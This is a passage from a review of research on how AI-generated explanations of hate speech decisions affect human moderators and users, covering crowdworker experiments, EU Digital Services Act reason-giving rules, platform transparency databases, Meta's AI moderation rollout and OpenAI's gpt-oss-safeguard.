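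The researchers recommend showing the arguments for both sides. When people saw both, their average ratings stayed close to those of people who had seen no explanation, so two-sided explanations avoided pushing readers toward one side. But they didn't help people tell hateful tweets from normal ones, except perhaps slightly in the step-by-step version. That version averaged 173 words per tweet, which few moderators who spend 18 seconds on a post would read. Of the 300 people who received it, 69 rated the tweet without scrolling to the end.

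### Correct explanations on difficult posts

Crowdworkers can also benefit from free text when it's correct. In *BiasX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023) had 454 people judge 30 posts. Ten were easy. The other 20 were difficult posts that a toxicity classifier had got wrong, of which ten contained subtle prejudice and ten sounded aggressive but were harmless. One set of participants had no help, and a second saw only the name of the group under attack. The other two sets saw that name plus a sentence explaining the implied stereotype (or why the post was harmless), written by the researchers for one set and by GPT-3.5 for the other.

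On the subtly prejudiced posts, the researchers' explanations raised accuracy by 7.2 percentage points compared with no help, and GPT-3.5's raised it by 2.4. The quality of the explanations seems to account for much of the gap. Only 60% of GPT-3.5's explanations for these posts had the right conclusion, compared with 90% for the aggressive but harmless posts and 100% for the easy ones. One of its explanations described a prejudiced post as harmless, and 39.8% of the people who read it judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4% of those without help.

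Even with the researchers' explanations, which were all correct, participants misjudged 36% of the subtly prejudiced posts. Several of these posts are jokes about a group, and some participants may have disagreed that they were prejudiced.

All three kinds of help raised the median time per post from 10.6 seconds to about 15. One version named only the targeted group, in one or two words, so reading time can't be the main cause. Zhang and colleagues believe the explanations made people think harder. More people found the task mentally demanding when they saw only the group (56%) than when they saw a full explanation (41%), perhaps because they had to work out what the post implied about that group. Filling in only the target slot may therefore add work without making the decision easier.

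### Tagged text for crowdworkers

Carvallo and colleagues tested something closer to a structured explanation. A model trained on GPT-4o's annotations tagged the words in a post that expressed an intent, such as a threat or derogation, or that named a group. The researchers call their 100 participants moderators, and an appendix describes them as trained professionals, but the participants were recruited through the crowdsourcing platform Clickworker. Each participant judged about 63 posts. The conditions included tags on random words.

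| What participants saw | Correct decisions | Seconds per post | Usefulness of tags (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tags | 67% | 27 | – |
| Group tags | 68% | 34 | 3.46 |
| Random group tags | 64% | 40 | 2.54 |
| Intent tags | 79% | 33 | 3.81 |
| Random intent tags | 66% | 38 | 2.69 |

With intent tags, people were 12 points more accurate than with no tags and 9 points more accurate than the classifier, which scored 70%. The paper's figure of 12.9% is those 9 points as a share of the classifier's score. Group tags barely helped, which makes sense because most posts about a group aren't hateful.

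Part of the gain may come from the verdict rather than the marked words, since a tag such as "threat" shows the reader how the model classified the post. A condition that named the intent without marking any words would have separated the two effects. The posts were also fairly clear cases, since at least four of five senior moderators had to agree on each one.

Random intent tags hardly changed accuracy but added 11 seconds per post. This suggests that people can recognize and disregard a tag that makes no sense. It doesn't show that they would notice a plausible mistake, such as an insult attached to the wrong group.

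In a smaller study, *Exploring Intensities of Hate Speech on Social Media*, Geleta, Eckelt and colleagues gave 40 volunteers, mostly students, a suggested label for each post. Some also saw a dashboard highlighting the words that most influenced the model. Among people who judged German posts, those with the dashboard agreed with the suggestions most often, at 76%. Among those who judged English posts, agreement was highest with AI labels that a person had revised. The groups were very small, and people can agree with a wrong label. The German model was right on only 68% of its test posts, so more agreement with it could mean more mistakes.

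### Unequal effects on readers

Explanations can also affect how readers feel, and some of these effects depend on who is reading. In *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked 283 people in the United States, about half of them Asian, to judge 12 tweets that a classifier had flagged as anti-Asian hate. Six of the flags were wrong. One group saw no explanation, one saw highlights on the words that had influenced the classifier, and one saw a counterfactual, a slightly edited version of the tweet that the classifier would not have flagged.

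Participants rated six negative feelings on a five-point scale before and after the task. The total rose by 3.4 points without explanations and by 1.7 with highlights. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that highlights let people look at a few words without taking in the whole tweet. That would also make people less likely to notice when the highlights are wrong, but the data don't show a resulting loss of accuracy. People with highlights were more accurate than people with counterfactuals.

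With counterfactuals, discomfort rose by 4.1 points among Asian participants and by 1.7 among the others. Asian participants also finished the 12 tweets faster, in 257 seconds compared with 349 for the others. The researchers point out that a platform could save money by giving such posts to moderators from the attacked group, who would then bear more of the distress.

Counterfactuals also slightly increased agreement with stereotypes about Asian people, compared with no explanation. The classifier passed some edited tweets that were still insulting, which may have suggested to readers that the remaining insult was acceptable. An explanation that marks one word as the problem could have the same effect if it leaves another insult unmarked.

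These findings need replication. The researchers compared five measures across three conditions and two groups, and most of their significant results have p-values between 0.01 and 0.05. With that many comparisons, chance alone would produce one or two significant results on average.

### Deliberately wrong advice in recent experiments

The most recent test that includes hate speech concerns users who report posts, not moderators. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to let people report illegal content, and reports must explain why the content is illegal. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) had 450 people in Germany go through a simulated feed with two illegal posts and choose the law each one broke. The cases covered hate speech, incitement to crime, banned symbols and drug sales.

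A third of the participants had no help. Another third saw one recommended law with a short reason. The rest saw arguments for and against several laws, with none selected in advance. Each person with help got correct advice on one of the two illegal posts and deliberately wrong advice on the other. When the advice was wrong, the arguments for the wrong law were stronger than those for the other laws.

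| Advice | Right law chosen, advice correct | Right law chosen, advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One recommendation with a reason | 86.7% | 46.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 82.0% | 74.0% |

Wrong recommendations cut accuracy by about 41 percentage points and wrong arguments by 8. Taken at face value, these figures mean that a single recommendation is better only if the system is right more than about 86% of the time. This break-even point is uncertain because the single recommendation's 4.7-point advantage when the advice was correct could be chance. People with a single correct recommendation were also faster, taking a median of 204 seconds compared with 236.

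Wrong suggestions did the most harm when they were close to the right answer, such as the law on incitement to crime in place of the one on hate speech, and the least when they had nothing to do with the post. This matches the result for random tags in the Clickworker study, and it suggests that a structured explanation with the wrong intent or a slightly wrong target is more dangerous than an absurd one. Neither kind of help improved the reasons people gave in their reports, even when they chose the right law.

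The closest comparison of prose explanations with highlighted words comes from education. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 crowdworkers whether a tutor's praise of a student was effective. GPT-4 supplied a label, which was wrong on 4 of the 20 items in each condition. Some conditions also showed GPT-4's reasoning in prose, highlights on the relevant words, or both. Every participant worked under all five conditions.

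| Help shown | Tutors' errors, AI wrong | Crowdworkers' errors, AI wrong | Tutors' errors, AI right | Crowdworkers' errors, AI right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 54% | 25% | 22% |
| Label | 66% | 76% | 21% | 13% |
| Label and highlights | 65% | 79% | 20% | 10% |
| Label and prose | 75% | 80% | 16% | 12% |
| All three | 72% | 84% | 16% | 8% |

Wrong labels misled both groups, and prose explanations made people follow them more often. Highlights had no significant effect on this. But prose also made people more willing to accept correct advice, so neither format clearly improved overall accuracy. No condition brought people up to the 80% accuracy that the AI achieved alone. Both formats added several seconds per item.

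The tutors followed the AI less than the crowdworkers did, whether it was right or wrong. This may reflect confidence more than skill, because the tutors were no more accurate than the crowdworkers without help (70% compared with 71%). When shown prose explanations, the tutors followed wrong advice almost as often as the crowdworkers did.

Over half of the participants' unaided answers were also wrong on the items that GPT-4 got wrong, so these items were harder. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found an extreme case of this in a test with general questions. On 76 items that a model had answered wrongly with low confidence, people working alone were right only 19.3% of the time. Showing them the model's top two answers led them to adopt wrong ones more often than not, but their accuracy didn't fall because they would mostly have been wrong anyway. Where people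 and models fail on the same items, having a person check the model's explanation does little to prevent errors.

### Why professionals and crowdworkers gave different results

Professional moderators became faster with explanations and no less accurate. Crowdworkers usually became slower, and their judgements shifted with the quality of the explanation.

| Experiment | Readers | Explanation | Wrong explanations | Effect on judgements | Effect on time |
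|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calabrese and colleagues (2024) | 25 professionals | Human-made tags | 20% | No significant change | 1.3 s faster |
| Wang and colleagues | 2,400 crowdworkers | GPT-3 prose | Half of the one-sided ones | Ratings moved by up to 0.48 points towards the wrong side | Not measured |
| Zhang and colleagues | 454 crowdworkers | GPT-3.5 prose | 17% | 2.4 points more accurate on subtle prejudice | 4–5 s slower |
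| Carvallo and colleagues | 100 crowdworkers | Machine-made intent tags | Not measured | 12 points more accurate | 6 s slower |
| Sekwenz and colleagues | 450 crowdworkers | One recommendation with a reason | Half | 41 points less accurate when the advice was wrong | Not compared with no help |

Training is the obvious explanation, though the tutors show that training in a field doesn't always protect people from persuasive prose. Snapchat's moderators apply a policy every day, and someone who already knows the answer is hard to persuade otherwise. The readers in the GPT-3 study were much less sure. Without an explanation, they rated normal tweets at 3.16, slightly on the hateful side of the scale's midpoint. Calabrese and colleagues also note earlier evidence that non-professionals often change their minds about a post's toxicity over time, even without new information.

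The format probably matters too. A tag makes a narrow claim about words the reader can see, so a reader can quickly check whether "boyfriend" is the target of an insult. Prose can bring in claims about history or the poster's motives that the post neither supports nor rules out. In one explanation, GPT-3 wrote that a tweet in favour of banning Nazis was hateful because it played down Nazi ideology. The tutoring experiment supports this directly, since it compared both formats with the same readers and the same wrong labels. However, it wasn't about hate speech, and its highlights didn't have slot labels.

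The error rate may have affected trust. Snapchat's moderators saw hundreds of explanations, most of them correct, and had time to notice that some were wrong. The people who read GPT-3's explanations apparently judged a single tweet each, so they couldn't learn how reliable the explanations were. It isn't obvious which situation is more dangerous, because a long run of correct explanations could also make people careless. The Snapchat study, in which 20% of explanations were wrong, couldn't test the effect of rarer or more common errors.

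Some of the difference comes from how the researchers measured the effect. A shift of half a point on a five-point scale can leave a yes-or-no decision unchanged, and annotators had disagreed on half of the tweets in the GPT-3 study. The researchers told the Snapchat moderators to judge the post and not the explanation, while readers in the GPT-3 study also had to rate how persuasive the explanation was, which drew attention to it. The Snapchat moderators might also have shown a shift if they had rated contested posts on the same scale.

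The speeds probably differ because moderators who know the policy can use tags to find the important words sooner, while crowdworkers have to learn what the tags mean and decide whether to believe them. Explanations therefore seem most likely to save time for people who already know the policy, and to improve accuracy for people who don't know it well.

No experiment seems to have shown both professional moderators and crowdworkers the same wrong explanations, once as tags and once as prose. That comparison would separate the effect of professional training from the effect of format. No one seems to have timed professional moderators using the actual output of a slot-filling model either, where the errors would occur on posts that are hard for the model.

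Such an experiment would need far more harmless posts than the 80 per condition in the Snapchat study. With 800, the smallest detectable drop in one moderator's accuracy would be about 4 points, compared with 13 for 80 posts. The experiment would also have to ask who was attacked and how, because yes-or-no answers don't show whether a moderator made the right decision for the wrong reason. It could otherwise follow the design of *ComplLLM* (2026), in which each participant judged the toxicity of online conversations with no help, with a bare AI label and with short explanations that quoted an excerpt, so differences between people could not be mistaken for differences between formats.

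## Evidence from platforms that use automated moderation

The experiments with readers end once someone has judged the post, but on a real platform other people use the explanation afterwards. The post's writer reads it before deciding whether to appeal, the appeal reviewer may see it next to the post, and auditors and developers may later study thousands of logged reasons. A wrong explanation could mislead any of them. There is little evidence about these later uses, because outsiders see mainly what platforms choose to record and seldom see the posts.

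### What EU law requires a platform to explain

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) imposes the most detailed legal duty to give reasons. Under Article 17, a platform that removes or demotes a post, or suspends an account, must send the affected user a statement of reasons. The statement must describe the restriction, the facts and circumstances behind it, and any use of automation. It must also identify the law or platform rule applied, explain why the content falls under it, and tell the user how to contest the decision.

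On a plain reading, a generic explanation falls short of Article 17 because it doesn't explain why the particular post breaks the rule. A structured explanation comes closer, but the article doesn't prescribe a format. It requires reasons that are "as precise and specific as reasonably possible" in the circumstances, and specific enough for the user to contest the decision effectively. Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) point out in *Towards More Granular Reasoning* that this standard has no benchmark, so platforms decide how specific to be.

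Under Article 20, users have at least six months to complain, free of charge. The platform must send the user a reasoned answer and reverse its decision if the complaint contains sufficient grounds. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform can't make them solely by automated means.

Because the complaint has to give grounds, a wrong explanation can lead the writer to contest the wrong point. For example, the Chinese post about manhole covers accuses people from Beijing in order to defend people from Henan. If a platform removed it and told the writer that it attacked people from Henan, the writer could truthfully reply that it defends them. A reviewer could then reject the complaint because the post attacks people from Beijing, a ground the writer never had a chance to address.

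*Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023) notes that the law also requires platforms to include the error rate of their automated moderation systems in their regular transparency reports. This rate covers only the decisions themselves, so a platform that removed the right posts but gave the wrong reason every time could report an error rate of zero.

### The reasons that platforms record

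Platforms must also send their statements of reasons, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) analysed the 131 million statements that large platforms submitted over ten days in November 2023. Of these, 99.8% cited a breach of the platform's own terms and 0.2% cited illegal content.

The database has a compulsory free-text field of up to 5,000 characters for the facts and circumstances of each decision. Most platforms filled it with stock text.

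| Platform | Facts and circumstances | Rule cited for breaches of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | One stock sentence for posts, another for accounts | Section 3.2 of the terms of service, every time |
| Instagram | The same two sentences | The section on how people can't use Instagram, every time |
| TikTok | A sentence saying that TikTok had investigated on its own initiative (98.5%) | Often a named rule, such as harassment and bullying (32.9%) or hate speech (8%), but sometimes just "Community Guidelines" (26.1%) |
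| Google Shopping | A paragraph on the kinds of information it considers (99.5%) | Often a specific fault, such as promotional text on an image (37%) |

For posts, Facebook used the sentence "This content was determined to violate terms of use". A reader of TikTok's entries can at least learn that a post broke the rule on hate speech, so they are roughly as informative as a generic explanation. Facebook's are less informative because every entry cites the same section number, which a reader can't use to distinguish hate speech from nudity. Only AliExpress regularly gave details of the individual case, for example that a seller had chosen the wrong brand name for a product.

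Kaushal and colleagues conclude that such entries don't necessarily let users identify which part of their content broke a rule or make a good case on appeal. They leave open whether stock text meets the legal standard.

The database is only indirect evidence of what users read. A platform may show a user the removed post and the relevant rule but send the Commission a shorter version. Quoting a post in a public record could also identify its writer, so the ban on personal data gives platforms a reason to leave out the words that a structured explanation would mark. November 2023 was also only two months after the database opened.

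Later studies suggest that the problem has persisted. Ranucci and colleagues cite a finding by Groesch, Birrer and colleagues (2025), in *Big data, small answers*, that nearly half of the platforms they analysed gave no meaningful information beyond the compulsory category. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) found that all eight platforms it examined departed from the Commission's reporting instructions, even after the Commission had standardised them. Some departures were formatting errors, while others arose because platforms interpreted the same field differently, so two platforms could record the same reason for different kinds of decision.

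### Vague reasons that are almost never wrong

The form that platforms fill in may be part of the problem. Platforms must assign each statement one of 17 categories. Fourteen name a kind of harm, such as illegal or harmful speech, and one of the other three covers any other violation of the platform's terms. Ranucci and colleagues show that this catch-all category has sub-categories, such as nudity and age restrictions, that overlap with the specific categories. A post that breaks a hate speech rule also breaks the terms that contain the rule, so a platform can often choose between two accurate categories.

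GPT-4.1 was used to test how often the categories overlap by assigning them to passages from the terms of 31 large online services. It chose the catch-all category for 21.4% of its 6,225 assignments, more than any other. This is weak evidence, because the one person who checked a sample agreed with only 12% of the catch-all labels. The overlap in the form is more convincing because anyone can see it in the category descriptions.

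(Ranucci and colleagues also describe the 99.8% figure as the share of statements that use the catch-all category. In the original study, it is the share that cite the platform's terms instead of a law. TikTok's entries on hate speech are among them, although they name a specific rule.)

A reason like "this violates our terms" is hard to prove wrong and gives the user nothing specific to dispute. A structured explanation makes claims that can be false, such as who the target is. If regulators punished inaccurate reasons more than vague ones, for example by requiring accuracy but not detail, platforms would have an incentive to stay vague. The database studies don't show that platforms think this way.

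Outsiders also can't add the missing detail afterwards with much confidence. Ranucci and colleagues describe one project that used language models to explain recorded statements by reference to the platform's terms. The database leaves out the posts, so a model can be used to explain the cited rule, but any account it produces of how the post broke that rule is a guess. The platform may also have applied something other than its written terms. Ranucci and colleagues cite a study of moderation in Germany in which the written terms accounted for only a fraction of one platform's removals.

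Many of the recorded decisions had no human reason behind them. *Trading nuance for scale?* examined 439 million statements from eight large platforms and found that the platforms enforced the vast majority of decisions automatically. A faithful explanation of those decisions would have to describe what a program did, and a stock sentence about a breach of the terms doesn't describe that.

### Appeals that a wrong reason prevents

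A convincing but wrong explanation could stop someone from appealing, and the platform's statistics might not show this. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 1,000 posts, 10% of the writers appeal, and reviewers reverse 60% of the appealed decisions. The platform restores 60 posts. If a false explanation persuades half of the people who would have appealed to give up, the platform restores only 30. Reviewers still reverse 60% of the decisions they see, but the number of reversals has halved, which looks like an improvement.

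These numbers are invented, and the effect could also be the opposite. An absurd explanation might lead people to appeal when a stock sentence would not have. The experiments on persuasion suggest that errors close to the truth mislead people most, so the explanations that suppress appeals would probably be the nearly correct ones.

Observational research on Reddit gives some idea of how explanations affect users' later behavior. Each Reddit community has its own moderators and rules, and moderators don't always explain removals. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019), in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, used a sample of 32 million posts to compare what users did after removals with and without an explanation. Users who received an explanation had lower odds of having later posts removed. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots.

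That is encouraging for automated explanations, but the study can't isolate the effect of a wrong one because nobody assigned the explanations at random. Moderators may explain more often to users who seem willing to learn, or communities that explain removals may also have clearer rules. Researchers can use regression to adjust for differences they can measure, but not for a moderator's impression of a user.

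The study also compared giving an explanation with giving none. It did not compare correct explanations with incorrect ones, which would require checking each explanation against the removed post and the community's rules.

Fewer removals after an explanation would be ambiguous evidence that the explanation worked. If a platform removes a post opposing hate and tells the writer that the problem was naming an ethnic group, the writer might stop mentioning that group or stop discussing racism. Later removals would fall, and the explanation would look successful, even though the writer had learned a false rule and stopped posting harmless content. A better study would randomly vary how specific the explanations of real removals are, check their accuracy, and record appeals as well as later posts.

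### Meta's change to more advanced AI

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would use more advanced AI for moderation on its apps over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. It said it would deploy each system only after it had consistently outperformed existing methods. It also said people would continue to play a key role in some decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts. It did not say the same about appeals over single posts, although in the EU Article 20 covers both.

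According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which draws on Financial Times reporting, Meta had already replaced roughly half of human moderation requests with language models. The company planned to raise that share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year.

Meta says that in its latest tests these systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people when acting on violating content, and found 10% more actual violations. But according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, several employees told the Guardian that the systems often miss nuance, especially in languages other than English, and take down posts they shouldn't. They also said that users now find it harder to get a mistake corrected.

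Both accounts could be true. Suppose human reviewers make 100 mistakes on a set of posts, 80 in English and 20 in a less common language. If a model makes 57 in English and 30 in the other language, it makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but 50% more in the second language. Meta's figure is an average, and the company's statement doesn't break it down by language or policy. The statement also gives no baseline, so 13% could mean that the error rate fell from 10% to 8.7% or from 2% to 1.74%.

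The employees' accounts are also limited because they come from unnamed insiders and contain no error rates. Some of the problems they describe involve staffing, since some teams have only half to two-thirds of their former members. When users can't reach anyone to correct a mistake, the cause may be job cuts as much as a bad model.

Neither side's evidence is about explanations. A model that makes fewer wrong removals could still misidentify the target, as GPT-5.5 did on many comments it labelled correctly in the Chinese benchmark tests.

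Meta's March announcement also introduced an AI support assistant that is meant to help users see why Meta took down their content and how to appeal. The assistant typically responds in under five seconds, and Meta reports that most people who gave feedback had a positive experience. Meta doesn't say whether the assistant receives the moderation system's own reasons or writes a new explanation from the post and the rule. If it writes a new one, the explanation could sound reasonable but differ from the actual reason for the decision, and the user would probably still rate the conversation as helpful.

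Wrong explanations could also affect Meta's future models. According to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, Meta trained its moderation models partly on earlier decisions by human reviewers in appeals. Those decisions exist only for removals that somebody contested. If misleading explanations discourage some groups of users from appealing, such as people who quote slurs to object to them, the training data will contain few corrections of wrongful removals of their posts.

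### The Oversight Board's position

The Oversight Board, an independent body that can make binding decisions on individual posts on Meta's platforms, responded to the announcement within about a week. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Board's four co-chairs (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) list better explanations for users among the possible benefits. They also warn that such systems struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and that Meta has to guard against hallucinations (invented content). They ask Meta to publish its test results so that outsiders can see how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones.

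*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech*, the Oversight Board's first evaluation of language models, published in July 2026, measured how often models refuse to write material such as flyers and poems that criticise governments. It didn't test whether models can explain why a post is hateful, and a model's willingness to criticise a government is weak evidence of that ability.

The Board has since taken up the use of language models in moderation, and in October 2026 CyberWell, a nonprofit that works against antisemitism online, sent it a public comment on the subject. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, CyberWell accepts that these models may improve explanations to users but gives examples of coded hate that they could miss. In one, a juice box emoji stands for Jews because "juice" sounds like "Jews". A model that didn't recognize the code would have no suitable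 span to mark, and might give a user who reported the post a confident explanation of why it was harmless.

### Reasoning text from gpt-oss-safeguard

Some newer moderation models produce an explanation with every decision. OpenAI released two of them, called gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025, and anyone can download and run them. A developer gives the model a written policy and a piece of content, and the model writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The developer can change the policy without retraining the model, for example to add professions to a platform's list of protected characteristics.

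The two documents that accompanied the release differ in how far they encourage developers to rely on the reasoning. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) says developers can review the reasoning to understand how the model reaches its decisions. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the technical report on the models, warns that the reasoning can contain hallucinated content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model was asked to interpret, so it might cite a rule the platform doesn't have.

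This is partly because OpenAI didn't directly reward or penalise the reasoning text when it trained the models. It first trained Safety Reasoner, the in-house tool on which the models are based, by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgements. A model can get that reward by giving the correct label, even if its argument is poor.

However, if OpenAI had rewarded reasoning that reads like a good policy analysis, the models might have learned to write that way regardless of how they reached their decisions. Unedited reasoning may therefore be more useful to a developer looking for faults, though less suitable to send to a user. A platform that copied it into a statement of reasons would be using it for a purpose that OpenAI's tests don't cover.

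Those tests score only labels. In the hardest one, the model received several policies at once and had to give the right label under all of them.

| Model | Right under every policy |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |

As with exact match, one error loses all the credit, so these scores are lower than the accuracy of the individual decisions. On an older moderation dataset, both gpt-oss-safeguard models had an F1 of 82.9%. Newer models would presumably score higher, but label scores don't measure whether the reasoning is correct.

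OpenAI also says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that the models are too slow and expensive to run easily on all of a platform's content. In its own systems, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to decide which content a slower reasoning model should examine. On a platform with the same design, the reasoning would cover only the posts the first classifier passed on, so an auditor reading all of it would learn nothing about the hateful posts the classifier missed.

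### What appeal reviewers and auditors have to work with

The reviewer of an appeal is supposed to catch errors in the first decision, but may rely on the same kind of model that was used to make it. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) surveys how platforms and researchers use language models in moderation. At the appeal stage, the models summarise evidence for human reviewers and draft explanations of decisions. Kath and colleagues expect this to make enforcement more consistent and to help users understand it.

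Consistency is useful only if the first reading was right. If a summary leaves out the sentence in which a writer rejects the hate they quote, the reviewer may approve the removal for the same wrong reason as the model. The platform would then have met the requirement for human involvement without getting a second opinion. A simple precaution would be to have reviewers read the post and record a decision before they see the model's explanation. This would take more time, and few studies of hate speech moderation have looked at the order in which reviewers see the post and the explanation.

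An auditor with access only to the public database can count how often a platform cites its hate speech rule but can't check the reasons, because the posts are missing. With the posts as well, the auditor could judge whether each recorded reason is plausible. Testing whether a reason is faithful, for example by deleting the cited words, would also require the version of the model that made the decision. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) calls the EU's statement of reasons the most developed record of its kind for individual decisions, but nothing the statement must contain would allow that test.

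Meta's announcement and its later statement give figures for detection and mistaken enforcement, and OpenAI's technical report gives figures for labels. None of them reports how often an explanation names the right target, words or rule. Platforms could measure this without new technology by having policy experts check a random sample of explanations against the posts, and they could publish the results by language and by rule.
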